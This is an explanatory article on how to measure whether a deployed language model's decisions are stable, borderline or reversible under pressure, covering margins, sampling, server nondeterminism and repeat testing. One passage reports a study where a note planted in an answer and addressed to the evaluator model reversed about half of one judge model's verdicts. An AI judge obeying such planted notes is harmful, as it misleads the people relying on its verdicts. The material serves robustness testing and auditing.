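# Stable, marginal and effort-intensive decisions in deployed language models

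## What stable, marginal and effort-intensive decisions are

The labels stable, marginal and effort-intensive classify a language model's decisions by how much it takes to change the outcome. A language model is a program that computes which piece of text is likely to follow the text it has received. A business can use one to approve insurance claims, screen job applicants or issue refunds, and someone then has to judge whether its decisions are reliable. That person usually sees one answer per case, and can't tell from it whether the model would decide the same case the same way an hour later, or whether it would have given a different answer to a claimant who argued back.

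The three labels are a working scheme rather than an established taxonomy. Researchers measure parts of it under names such as flip rate, margin, self-consistency and perturbation stability. They sometimes use the same name for different quantities, so the terms need to be defined before the numbers make sense.

### How an output becomes a decision

A decision is the one outcome, from a fixed set such as approve or refuse, that a model's output commits the system to. Several steps lie between the model and that outcome. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through them with the example of a customer-support system that handles a refund dispute. The model receives the customer's message, the refund policy and the account history as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a raw score for every token that could come next. Their toy version has only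 four candidates: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A function known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of candidate $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how evenly the probability is spread over the candidates. At $T = 1$ the four probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A procedure called the decoder picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then scores the next position. The decision exists only once the output is complete and ordinary software has parsed it into an action, such as a query to the order database.

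Two outputs can therefore differ in every sentence and express the same decision, or differ in one word and express opposite decisions. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for counting changes of decision separately from similarity of text. Parsing the decision from the text also adds some error. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a second model sorted the replies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to harmful requests into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. The share of requests with at least one change of decision across the settings tried was 32% when one model did the sorting and 27.3% when another did.

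A decision model is built to return a choice, a yes or no, or a score instead of text. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested 14 decision models, including TypeSafe's Jev, as judges of other models' answers. These models return a probability for every option, and the software around them can pick the option with the highest.

### Why the same case can come out differently

A run is one execution of the model on one case. The most familiar reason two runs differ is that the decoder may choose tokens at random according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. With Hydari and Iqbal's toy numbers, about 64% of runs would start by looking up the order and about 20% would escalate. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the share that look up the order to 86.9%, and raising it to 2 reduces that share to 45.3%, although the model's scores stay the same.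 One different token early in a run can also change everything after it, because the model computes each token from the text so far.

A model's answers can vary even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the top candidate. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load. Computers round when they add numbers of different sizes, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches. The batch size varies with traffic and changes the order of the additions, so the same request can receive slightly different scores at busy and quiet hours. These differences usually don't affect the answer, but they can change the top candidate when the two best scores are nearly equal, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. Models that write out long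 reasoning before they answer are more affected, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the reasoning.

Other causes lie outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal list changed databases, different retrieved documents, timeouts and model updates by the provider. In these cases the model has not really received the same input twice, even if the clerk resubmits the claim unchanged.

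A case therefore has a probability for each outcome, and a single answer is one draw from that distribution. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, estimates how often a system recommends each action by running it repeatedly under a fixed set-up. The probabilities vary widely between cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models repeatedly compared pairs of answers on 29 tasks under identical conditions. Verdicts changed about 14% of the time on average, but many questions never produced a change and others came close to a coin toss, so the average described neither group well.

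The usual measure of how close a case is to such a toss is the margin, the leading option's lead over the next one. This is usually the difference between their log-probabilities. In the refund example at $T = 1$, the margin is 2.5 minus 1.35, or 1.15.

### The smallest push that changes the outcome

A flip is a change of decision between two runs, or between two versions of a case. The flip rate is the share of decisions that change under a stated variation. Decisions fall into kinds according to the smallest variation that flips them.

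A marginal decision is either borderline, meaning it changes when the same input is repeated, or easily flipped, meaning it changes under an alteration that should not matter, such as listing "refuse" before "approve". An effort-intensive decision stays the same under repeats and harmless alterations but changes under deliberate pressure of a stated size. A stable decision does not change under any variation or pressure within the tested range.

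Suppose an insurer runs three claims through the same model, 50 times each, and then tries to change each result.

- Claim A: the model approves it in 50 of 50 runs, and goes on approving it under every test the insurer tries.
- Claim B: the model approves it in 27 of 50 runs and refuses it in the other 23.
- Claim C: the model approves it in 50 of 50 runs and under harmless rewording, but refuses it after a sustained counter-argument.

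Claim A is stable, claim B is marginal (specifically, borderline) and claim C is effort-intensive. An insurer who ran each claim once would have a slightly better than even chance of seeing all three approved. Running each claim fifty times would reveal that B is marginal, but no number of repeats would distinguish A from C, because repeating a claim doesn't involve trying to change the decision.

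Park found a contrast similar to the one between A and C. Park wrote 20 business dilemmas with two defensible options each. In one, tests at a food plant show contamination below the legal limit but rising, and the company can continue production and monitor the contamination or halt production and look for the source. The commercial models OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 both chose the more cautious option in all 50 baseline runs of every dilemma, so repeated runs alone did not distinguish them. Park then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, which made 60 combinations of dilemma and pressure per model. The majority choice reversed in 15 of the 60 for GPT-5 mini and in 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

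Even a record of fifty out of fifty leaves some uncertainty. Park puts the lower end of the 95% interval for such a record at 0.929, so a system that refuses claim A once in every fourteen runs could still have produced it.

The two ways of being marginal need different tests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives an example of borderline decisions. Jev judged five times whether chemistry answers met the criteria of a marking scheme. In the plain yes-or-no format, 2.9% of the judgments changed at least once, and all of those had an average probability within 0.1 of 0.5. The probabilities shifted slightly on most items, but these shifts didn't change the verdict when the probability was far from 0.5.

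A decision can come out the same on every repeat and still be easy to flip. Subramanian sent 50 requests repeatedly to five hosted decision models and got the same verdict for 96–100% of them. When only the order of the two answers being compared changed, the strongest models in the study reversed 7.7–12.9% of their verdicts on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs, and the small model Kev-4B reversed 38.6%. The repeat check was small, so the comparison is rough, but an auditor who only repeated the requests would probably have missed most of these flips. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), a protocol for auditing demographic bias in decision models, therefore reports changes between repeats separately from changes after the options are swapped.

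A test for easily flipped decisions also needs repeated runs of the unchanged case. The flip rate across those runs is the noise floor, and a flip rate under rewording means little without it. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) added narrative content to approve-or-deny cases and found flips in 194 of 6,734 pairs (2.9%), 88 from deny to approve and 106 from approve to deny. The near-even split suggests that the stories did not pull decisions in one direction. It is also consistent with flips caused by random sampling, which was switched on and could have produced them without any story.

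### An older distinction from psychological testing

Psychologists faced a similar problem with questionnaires and long ago separated two kinds of reliability. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between repeated sittings of the same test. Parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between different versions of a test that should measure the same thing. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, apply both to language models under new names. Sampling stability is the agreement between repeated runs of the same input, and it is low for borderline decisions. Perturbation stability is the agreement between versions of an input that differ only in ways that should not matter, and it is low for easily flipped decisions.

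Their experiment offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens (a made-up currency) and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They varied the sure amount from 5 to 15, asked 50 times at each step, and located the amount at which the model was indifferent. Because this amount is a number, they report its spread across repeats instead of a rate of agreement. A smaller spread means a steadier model. The spread was 0.312 tokens for Claude Opus 5 and at most 0.034 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For a decision like approve or refuse, the share of matching runs measures steadiness instead.

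Neither kind of reliability covers claim C, because both concern whether results agree when nothing relevant has changed. Identifying an effort-intensive decision requires trying to change it.

### Where the lines fall

The evaluator chooses where to draw the lines between the three kinds of decision, and has to state those choices. In *The Instability of Safety*, 68% of the 876 harmful requests led to the same decision in all 20 configurations of random seed and temperature. If one change in 20 is enough to make a decision marginal, the remaining 32% are marginal. The paper also applies a stricter criterion, a stability index below 0.8, to the same replies, and by that standard only 14.3% of the requests show substantial instability.

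The line between a trivial push and a deliberate one is harder to draw. Mikaelson and colleagues count an extra sentence saying that a financial advisor will review the answer as harmless. Park's crisis framing, which announces likely bankruptcy within months, is only a couple of sentences long but counts as pressure. Length does not settle the matter, and what the sentence adds and who can add it seem better guides. A one-sentence objection that any user can add may reasonably count as trivial. If claimants write to the insurer in free text, many of them will object as a matter of course, so an approval or refusal that depends on such an objection is marginal for practical purposes. An insurer whose claimants can only tick boxes might classify the same decision as effort-intensive. Either classification is fine as long as the evaluator says which one applies.

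A model should sometimes change its decision when the facts change. If the insurer learns that the policy had lapsed before the accident, the model should refuse a claim it had approved. Mikaelson and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing stability from consistency across larger changes of task. Claude Opus 5, for instance, was more cautious with the gamble when acting for a human than for itself, which may well be appropriate. A test of stability has to keep the relevant facts fixed, or the evaluator must at least say which changes of fact should alter the decision.

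A decision is called stable only relative to the arguments tried so far. The decision on claim A withstood the arguments the insurer tried, but a longer or cleverer one might put it in the same category as claim C. A stable decision can also be wrong, since a model can approve a fraudulent claim 50 times out of 50 and defend the approval against every objection.

### Two senses of effort

"Effort" has two meanings in this field, and only the first, effort to reverse, makes a decision effort-intensive. Effort to reverse is the smallest tested amount of argument, context or persistence that changes a decision. The second, reasoning effort, is the amount of computation a model uses before deciding. It is usually counted in reasoning tokens, which the model generates as intermediate working before its answer.

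In Subramanian's results, Qwen3.5-4B, a small general-purpose model with a budget of 4,000 tokens for reasoning, took a median of 117 seconds per judgment, while Kev-4B, a decision model of the same size, took 0.70 seconds. Qwen3.5-4B was also more accurate on JudgeBench, at 84.0% against 68.3% for Kev-4B with a checklist. These results show a difference in reasoning effort, but not how easily an opponent could overturn either model's verdicts.

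Subramanian tested resistance separately by adding a note to the worse answer, addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed none of the decision model DReX-Max's correct verdicts and 49.0% of Mercury-Decide's. Both models answer without written reasoning, so the number of reasoning tokens could not have predicted which was more resistant. Likewise, claim C's record of 50 approvals and one successful counter-argument would look the same whether the model had approved the claim in under a second or after two minutes of intermediate working.

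## Why decisions close to the boundary change first

A model's scores for a case shift slightly whenever something about the run changes, such as when a claimant mistypes a word, the server groups requests differently or the provider installs a compressed version of the model. Most of these shifts don't change the decision, and the decisions that do change are mostly those where the leading option was only slightly ahead.

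### From a shifted score to a flipped decision

Take a model that answers "approve" or "refuse" in a single token, and let $m$ be the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$m = \log P(\text{approve}) - \log P(\text{refuse})$$

If the decoder takes the more probable option, the model approves when $m$ is positive and refuses when it is negative, so the boundary lies at zero. The margin $g$ is the absolute value of $m$. Both are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. At a margin of 0.1 nats, the two options have probabilities of about 52.5% and 47.5%. At 1 nat the probabilities are about 73% and 27%, and at 3 nats they are about 95% and 5%.

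Suppose the model approves a claim with $m = 0.1$. A disturbance that lowers $m$ by 0.05 leaves the approval in place, but one that lowers it by 0.2 turns it into a refusal. A disturbance that raises $m$ by 0.2 strengthens the approval. A disturbance therefore flips the decision only if it pushes $m$ toward the boundary by more than the original margin.

The flip rate over many cases depends on how many of them lie near the boundary. The density of margins at zero, written $\rho(0)$, is the share of cases per nat of margin right beside the boundary. At a density of 0.1 per nat, about 2% of cases have a margin below 0.2 nats. A shift of 0.2 nats toward the boundary flips all of these, and the same shift in the other direction flips none. If disturbances go each way equally often, half of the 2% flip, so the flip rate is 1%. For shifts $\Delta$ of varying size, the same reasoning gives

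$$\text{flip rate} \approx \frac{\rho(0) \times \text{mean}\,|\Delta|}{2}$$

The factor of 1/2 applies when margins are measured by $g$, which is never negative and so counts close approvals and close refusals together. The signed difference $m$ spreads the same cases over both sides of zero, at half the density (0.05 per nat in the example), so an analyst who uses $m$ should leave out the 1/2.

The approximation also assumes that the shifts are small compared with the spread of margins and that close cases shift by about as much as the others.

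### A test on compressed models

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested this reasoning on 802 altered copies of 19 open models. Most of the copies were compressed to save memory, either by storing the model's internal numbers less precisely or by removing some of them. Others had random noise added. At every position in a text, Felicio checked whether the original and the altered copy ranked the same token first. Both always received the same preceding text, so an early disagreement could not cause later ones.

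A density of 0.1 per nat is realistic, since Felicio measured 0.097 for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. The 1/2 assumes that half of shifts go toward the boundary, and among positions with small margins, the median share that did was 50.4%. When Felicio put measured densities and shifts into the formula, the actual flip rate was between 0.93 and 1.09 times the predicted one, depending on the type of text. Part of the error comes from positions where a third token overtakes the leader, which the formula ignores.

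Using the formula requires the margin at every position. Felicio found that a simpler quantity, total variation, predicts the flip rate about as well. Total variation is the amount of probability that a disturbance moves from some options to others:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of option $i$ before and after the disturbance. If approval falls from 0.55 to 0.48 and refusal rises from 0.45 to 0.52, the total variation is 0.07. Across the 802 copies, the ratio of the flip rate to the average total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. So if compression moves 2% of the probability on average, about 2% of the top tokens change.

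We expect a ratio near one from the margin argument. With two options, a small shift $\Delta$ moves about $p(1-p)|\Delta|$ of probability, where $p$ is the probability of the leading option. This amount is largest at the boundary and shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. If the density of margins is constant, the total over all margins is $\rho(0)|\Delta|/2$, the same expression as the flip rate. Real models depart from this in two ways that roughly cancel. Large margins are rarer than a constant density implies, which raises the ratio, and tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it.

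Felicio also proves an exact limit for single cases. The top option can change only if the total variation is at least half of its lead in probability. An approval at 55 to 45 can therefore change only if at least 0.05 of the probability moves, while one at 95 to 5 requires at least 0.45. The limit applies to any disturbance, including a deliberate one.

### Why KL divergence converts less well

Reports on compressed models usually give the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which is the average of $\log(p_i/q_i)$ weighted by the original probabilities. It has two drawbacks as a guide to flips.

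KL grows with the square of the shift. Take two options at 50% each. A shift of 0.2 nats gives a total variation of about 0.05 and a KL of about 0.005. Doubling the shift doubles the total variation to about 0.10 and would double the number of flips, but it quadruples the KL to about 0.02. The number of flips therefore grows with the square root of KL, so a compression method that cuts KL to a quarter only halves the flips.

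The second, more serious drawback is that reports usually average KL over all tokens before anyone takes a square root. Suppose that in one text each of 100 tokens has a KL of 0.01, and in another a single token has a KL of 1 and the other 99 have a KL of 0. The average KL is 0.01 in both. But the average of the square roots, which is closer to what determines flips, is 0.1 in the first text and 0.01 in the second. Felicio found that on school mathematics problems most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, so a given average KL corresponds to fewer flips than on encyclopedia prose.

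The number of flips per unit of square-root KL varied about fourfold across models and texts. Felicio then compared pairs of copies from different models and texts whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. In 11% of the pairs, the copy with the lower KL had changed more choices. For total variation this happened in 1%. Within one model and one text KL ordered nearly every pair correctly, so it is fine for choosing between two compressed versions tested side by side. (KL also has a separate use, in setting a threshold for reversing one particular decision.)

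Total variation also has exceptions, as in a later test on three more models, where the ratio fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo on code. A flip rate does not measure whether the changes were harmful. Two compressed copies of Gemma-3-4B changed nearly the same share of tokens on mathematics problems, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

For someone who relies on a model's decisions, the main limitation is that Felicio counted changed tokens. If 1% of tokens change independently, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing at least one changed token. Felicio found that changes cluster, so the real figure is lower. Many of these changes may only swap one phrase for another without changing the decision. A 1% token flip rate therefore doesn't imply a 1% decision flip rate, unless the model gives its decision in one token and the measurement covers only that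 token.

### Typing errors and close answers

A test on multiple-choice answers comes closer to measuring decisions. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 3,360 questions in French, on tasks from reading comprehension to mathematics, and then the same questions with missing apostrophes, missing accents or typing mistakes. These errors affected about 2.5–5% of the words in the light version and about 5–10% in the heavy version. The models answered without written reasoning, and between 3.2% and 11.5% of their answers changed, depending on the model and the number of errors.

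Yu and colleagues sorted the originally correct answers into four equal groups by margin, measured as the difference in probability between the top two answers. The group with the smallest margins contained 73–97% of the answers that turned from correct to incorrect with light errors, and 63–94% with heavy errors, compared with about 25% if margins had no influence.

A close answer is still unlikely to flip. Qwen3-14B, one of the larger models, lost 90 correct answers under heavy errors, and 75 of these were in the group with the smallest margins. That group held roughly 660 answers, so about 11% of it flipped, compared with under 1% of the other three groups combined.

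Most of them survived because a flip also requires a large enough shift. The heavy errors reduced the lead of Qwen3-14B's correct answer by an average of 0.15 nats across all questions, but by 1.46 nats among the answers that flipped. Some gap is inevitable because answers with unusually large shifts are more likely to flip. Still, an auditor who looks only at margins will flag many cases that never change.

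Larger disturbances should also affect cases further from the boundary. The results were consistent with this in five of the six models, where the group with the smallest margins accounted for a smaller share of losses under heavy errors than under light ones.

### Shifts that push every case the same way

So far the disturbances have pushed toward the boundary about as often as away from it, but some text pushes nearly every case in one direction. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked small open models yes-or-no questions about pictures, such as whether an object was present. They then repeated each question with an unrelated encyclopedia passage added. If $m_0$ is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" before the passage, and $m_c$ is the same difference afterwards, a straight line describes the change fairly well:

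$$m_c \approx a\,m_0 + b$$

The slope $a$ stretches or compresses the margins, and the offset $b$ shifts them all by the same amount. The answer now changes where $a\,m_0 + b = 0$, so the boundary has moved from 0 to $-b/a$ on the original scale.

With $a = 1$ and $b = -0.4$, for example, the boundary moves to 0.4. A "yes" with an original margin of 0.3 ends up at −0.1 and becomes a "no". The same happens to every "yes" with an original margin between 0 and 0.4, and all other decisions stay the same.

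If the density of margins is again 0.1 per nat, divided equally between the two answers, a systematic shift of 0.4 nats towards refusal flips 2% of all cases. By the earlier formula, random shifts with an average size of 0.4 nats would also flip 2%, but they would turn about as many refusals into approvals as the reverse, so an insurer's overall approval rate would hardly move. The systematic shift would only turn approvals into refusals, lowering the approval rate by two percentage points.

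Wang and colleagues measured larger shifts. For two models on four sets of questions, $a$ was between 0.48 and 0.62 and $b$ between −0.92 and −1.61. These values put the new boundary between 1.9 and 2.8 nats, so the fitted line turns a "yes" that had a probability of 85% into a "no". Cases with small original margins again flipped most often.

A slope below 1 flips no decisions by itself when $b = 0$, because the boundary stays at zero. But a slope of 0.5 halves every margin, so the next disturbance flips more cases. Wang and colleagues suggest that margins shrink because a language model combines information from its input as a weighted average. The weights add up to one, so any added text takes weight away from the picture and the question. If the picture and question keep a share $\lambda$ of the weight, the new margin is roughly $\lambda m_0 + (1-\lambda)m_C$, where $m_C$ is the margin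 that the added text would produce alone. This has the same form as the fitted line. Wang and colleagues offer this explanation as a first-order account and don't claim to have established the cause.

The direction of the flips supports the idea of a systematic shift, at least for some models. When the passage came with a note that it was possibly related to the picture, Qwen2-VL-7B changed 11.6% of its answers on one set of questions, and its share of "yes" answers fell by 11.6 points. Nearly every change must therefore have gone from "yes" to "no". By contrast, the narrative additions in *The Paradox of Robustness* produced flips split almost evenly between the two directions, as random shifts would.

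However, the line accounts for only 74–90% of the variation in the new margins. In one case, LLaVA-1.5 on the GQA questions, the share of "yes" answers rose slightly after the passage was added, even though the fitted offset was negative.

An operator can partly undo a systematic shift by subtracting $b$ and dividing by $a$. Wang and colleagues did this for LLaVA-1.5 on questions they had not used to fit the line, and the share of changed answers on one set fell from 16.6% to 6.1%. The starting figure is hard to reconcile with the 2.3% they report for the same model and questions in their main comparison, so the direction of the improvement seems more reliable than its exact size. This correction would not work on random shifts, because they have no common offset to subtract.

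The slope also depends on the content of the added text. It was lowest when the text contradicted the correct answer, higher when the text was irrelevant and highest when the text supported the answer. A decision with a large enough margin to withstand typing errors may therefore still change after a counter-argument, as with claim C. The initial margin does not indicate how far an argument will move it.

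### Reading the scores as preferences

Economists have a standard model of how people choose from a fixed set of options, the conditional logit model, which they owe to Daniel McFadden. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that a language model's choice of a single token follows the same rule exactly. In the conditional logit model, each option $i$ has a utility $u_i$. The chooser adds random noise to each utility and takes the option with the highest total:

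$$U_i = u_i + \tau\,\varepsilon_i$$

If the noise terms $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probabilities of choosing each option are those of the softmax function. The model's raw scores, or logits, take the place of the utilities, and the temperature $\tau$ sets the amount of noise. For two options,

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{u_A - u_B}{\tau}$$

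At a temperature of 1, the difference in log-probability equals the difference in utility. Researchers can read an open model's utilities from a single run, whereas they have to infer a human subject's utilities from many choices.

A decision can be marginal because it changes when someone repeats the same input or when someone rewords the case. Repeating the input changes only the noise, while rewording the case shifts the utilities themselves. Either change can easily reverse the choice if the utilities are close, but is unlikely to if they are far apart.

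Calling the scores utilities does not imply that the model wants anything, and it is an open question whether they behave like stable preferences. Buchanan and Foster tested this by having twelve models choose between investments, for example one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and one with 12% and 20%. The models ranked the investments consistently across comparisons and nearly always preferred one with a higher return and lower risk. However, the strength of a preference could change when the researchers reordered the options or added a third that was worse than both. The ranking mostly stayed the same, and the choice changed only when the model was nearly indifferent.

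### When the margin is hidden or comes too late

Companies that host models may not reveal the probabilities. Buchanan and Foster read the logits of open models, but had to estimate the preferences of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from repeated choices. An auditor can estimate the margin of a one-token decision in the same way. At a temperature of 1, claim B's 27 approvals and 23 refusals give an estimated margin of $\log(27/23)$, or about 0.16 nats.

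The method works less well for one-sided records. For a record of 50 out of 50, Park's lower limit of 0.929 for the true approval rate corresponds to a margin of about 2.6 nats, and the record sets no upper limit on the margin. The true margin could be 3 nats or 10, and a decision with a 10-nat margin would withstand a much larger disturbance.

Even visible margins can be coarse, because many models compute in a 16-bit number format that rounds logits to steps of between 0.0625 and 0.25 nats. Felicio found that this rounding produced exact ties between the top two tokens at a median of about 1% of positions, and had to recompute the final scores at higher precision to estimate the density of margins near zero. Rounding of this size hardly matters for a margin of 5 nats, but it can hide the order of the options in the cases most likely to flip.

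Models that write out their reasoning before deciding present a different problem, and Buchanan and Foster left them out of their study. Suppose such a model writes two pages about a claim, concludes that the policy excludes the damage, and then has to produce "approve" or "refuse". "Refuse" may now have a probability of 99.9%, a margin of about 7 nats, because the model has already reached its conclusion. Another run on the same claim might conclude the opposite and approve it by an equally large margin. The uncertainty would then lie in which line of reasoning the model follows, and it would show up only in the share of complete runs that end in each decision. If claim B came from such a model, all 50 runs could end with a margin of 7 nats, and an auditor who recorded only the final token of one run would think the decision was stable.

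## Running the same case again

The simplest test of a decision's stability is to run the same case several times and count how often the outcome changes. This separates claim B, which the model approved in 27 of 50 runs, from claims A and C, which it approved every time. It also measures how much the outcome varies when the case stays the same, which is the baseline for any later test that changes the case.

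### The procedure

1. Freeze the system. Keep the model version, the full prompt and the settings (including the temperature) exactly as they are in production. If the system looks up documents or account records, save what it found and supply the same material in every run.
2. Run each case several times, starting a new session each time. Switch off any cache that would return a stored answer.
3. Record the decision and keep the full text of the output.
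4. Compute agreement and normalised entropy for each case separately.

The "model version" in step 1 includes the format used to store the model's numbers. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) compared the original of Clef, a decision model from Cloudflare, with a copy compressed to about 4 bits per number. The copy answered 1,000 of 31,275 questions differently. Of those answers, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 went from wrong to right, and the other 134 went from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy therefore barely changed, and an operator who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the switch.

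Agreement is the share of runs that end in the most common decision. It is 1 for claim A and 0.54 for claim B. Normalised entropy measures how evenly the runs are spread over all the possible decisions:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of runs that end in decision $i$, $K$ is the number of possible decisions, and a decision that never occurs contributes zero. $H$ is 0 when every run ends in the same decision and 1 when the runs split evenly across all $K$ decisions. Claim A scores 0 and claim B scores 0.995.

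With two options, agreement and entropy rank cases in the same order, so entropy adds nothing, but with three it can separate cases that have the same agreement. One request in *The Instability of Safety* received 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers in 20 runs, which gives an agreement of 0.55 and an entropy of 0.84. If the model had instead given 11 partial answers and 9 refusals, never complying in full, agreement would be the same but entropy would be only 0.63. Entropy also rises steeply at first. One refusal in 50 runs, or 2%, gives an entropy of 0.14, so entropy can't be read as the share of runs that disagreed.

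### Random draws and seeds

When the temperature is above zero, most of the variation usually comes from the decoder's random draws. A computer generates these from a starting number, called the seed, and the same seed produces the same draws. If the model's scores are also the same, the output will be too. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed controls only the draws and does not remove the numerical differences between runs.

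A repeat test should therefore use a new seed for each run, unless the production system uses a fixed seed. If every run shares one seed, claim B could be approved in all 50 runs with that seed and refused in all 50 with another.

### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero the model does not sample tokens at random, so the seed has no effect. Outputs can still vary, and the main study of this variation, published by Thinking Machines in 2025, traces it to the other requests on the server.

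Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Thinking Machines found that when a language model answers a request, this order does not depend on which of the graphics processor's cores happen to finish first, contrary to what many engineers had assumed. They repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, and the results matched to the last bit.

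Kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, divide up long sums differently for large and small batches. According to *LLM-42* (2026), this affects several kinds of operation in the model, and the resulting small differences carry over from layer to layer and token to token. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give the same answers, but a customer can't control what everyone else sends.

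Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so a count of distinct responses can greatly overstate how often a decision would change. When Thinking Machines switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

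The fix slows the server down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Flide* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a slowdown of 34% for a different implementation. It also presents a system for running decision models, with an optional mode that keeps answers identical under any load.

Some studies have counted changed decisions instead of changed texts. Li and colleagues compared the answers of Qwen3.5 models when the server had one client and when it had 64. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland, up to 3.2% of the answers differed in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. But when Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, reran the small decision model Laya with different batch sizes and row orders, none of its 2,294 decisions changed. They also cite a finding that reordering the options changes 12–23% of answers in models of this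 kind.

Numerical precision probably explains part of the contrast. Khan and Tiwari ran Laya with 32-bit numbers, while language models commonly run with less precise 16-bit ones. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, tested the effect of precision on small text classifiers they had trained themselves. Changing the batch size never changed a label at 32 bits, but at 16 bits it shifted probabilities by as much as 56.7 percentage points and changed some labels, mostly those with small margins.

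Kasa and colleagues also found a batching effect unrelated to rounding. To process texts of different lengths together, a server pads the shorter ones with blank tokens. Some of the classifiers numbered word positions from the left edge of the padded row, so a longer text in the batch shifted the position of every word in a shorter one, effectively changing the model's input. Changing the amount of padding changed about one in five of these classifiers' labels, including some that were far from a tie. Numbering only the real words removed the effect, and the two pretrained models that Kasa and colleagues checked (Qwen3 and ModernBERT) did not have it.

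### Restarts and changes of software

The same model can also give different decisions after its server restarts. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured this on 2,400 questions with two sizes of Clef, using three engines (the software that loads a model and runs requests through it). The table shows how many decisions changed.

| What changed | Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) | Clef (27 billion) |
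|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit model | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit model | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit model | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit model | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, from transformers to llama.cpp | 6 | 16 |
| Engine, from transformers to vLLM | 8 | 13 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |

Even the largest figure is under 1% of the questions. The llama.cpp server handled one request at a time, which may be why its results repeated exactly. The vLLM server handled up to 16 at once, so its restart figures include some effects of batching.

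Blagojevich and Sunderland started the 4-bit version of Clef a third time. The third start differed from the second on 4 decisions and from the first on 22, so an operator who restarted a server only once could have underestimated the variation by a factor of five. They tested two explanations for the differences, and the results supported neither.

In an earlier check, one running vLLM server reproduced its scores bit for bit, but a new server with identical settings gave scores that differed by up to 0.94, several times claim B's estimated margin of 0.16 nats. An auditor who made all 50 runs on one server in one quiet hour could therefore find perfect agreement and still see the decision change the following week. Spreading the runs over busy and quiet hours, and restarting the server between some of them where possible, gives a better estimate of the decisions claimants will get.

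### How many runs to make

Running a case three or five times will usually reveal an even split but will often miss a lopsided one. If a model approves a claim 90% of the time, three runs all give the same answer with probability $0.9^3 + 0.1^3$, or 73%, and five runs do so 59% of the time. The table gives the chance that a case passes the check, meaning that every run gives the same answer.

| True split | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 50 runs |
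|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54/46 | 25% | 7% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 60/40 | 28% | 9% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 80/20 | 52% | 33% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 90/10 | 73% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99/1 | 97% | 95% | 90% | 61% |

If claim B's true split matches the recorded 27 to 23, five runs would all give the same answer about one time in fifteen, making the claim look consistent.

A record without any dissent also puts a limit on how common dissent can be. If a model refuses a claim in a share $q$ of runs, the chance of seeing no refusal in $n$ runs is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

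$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

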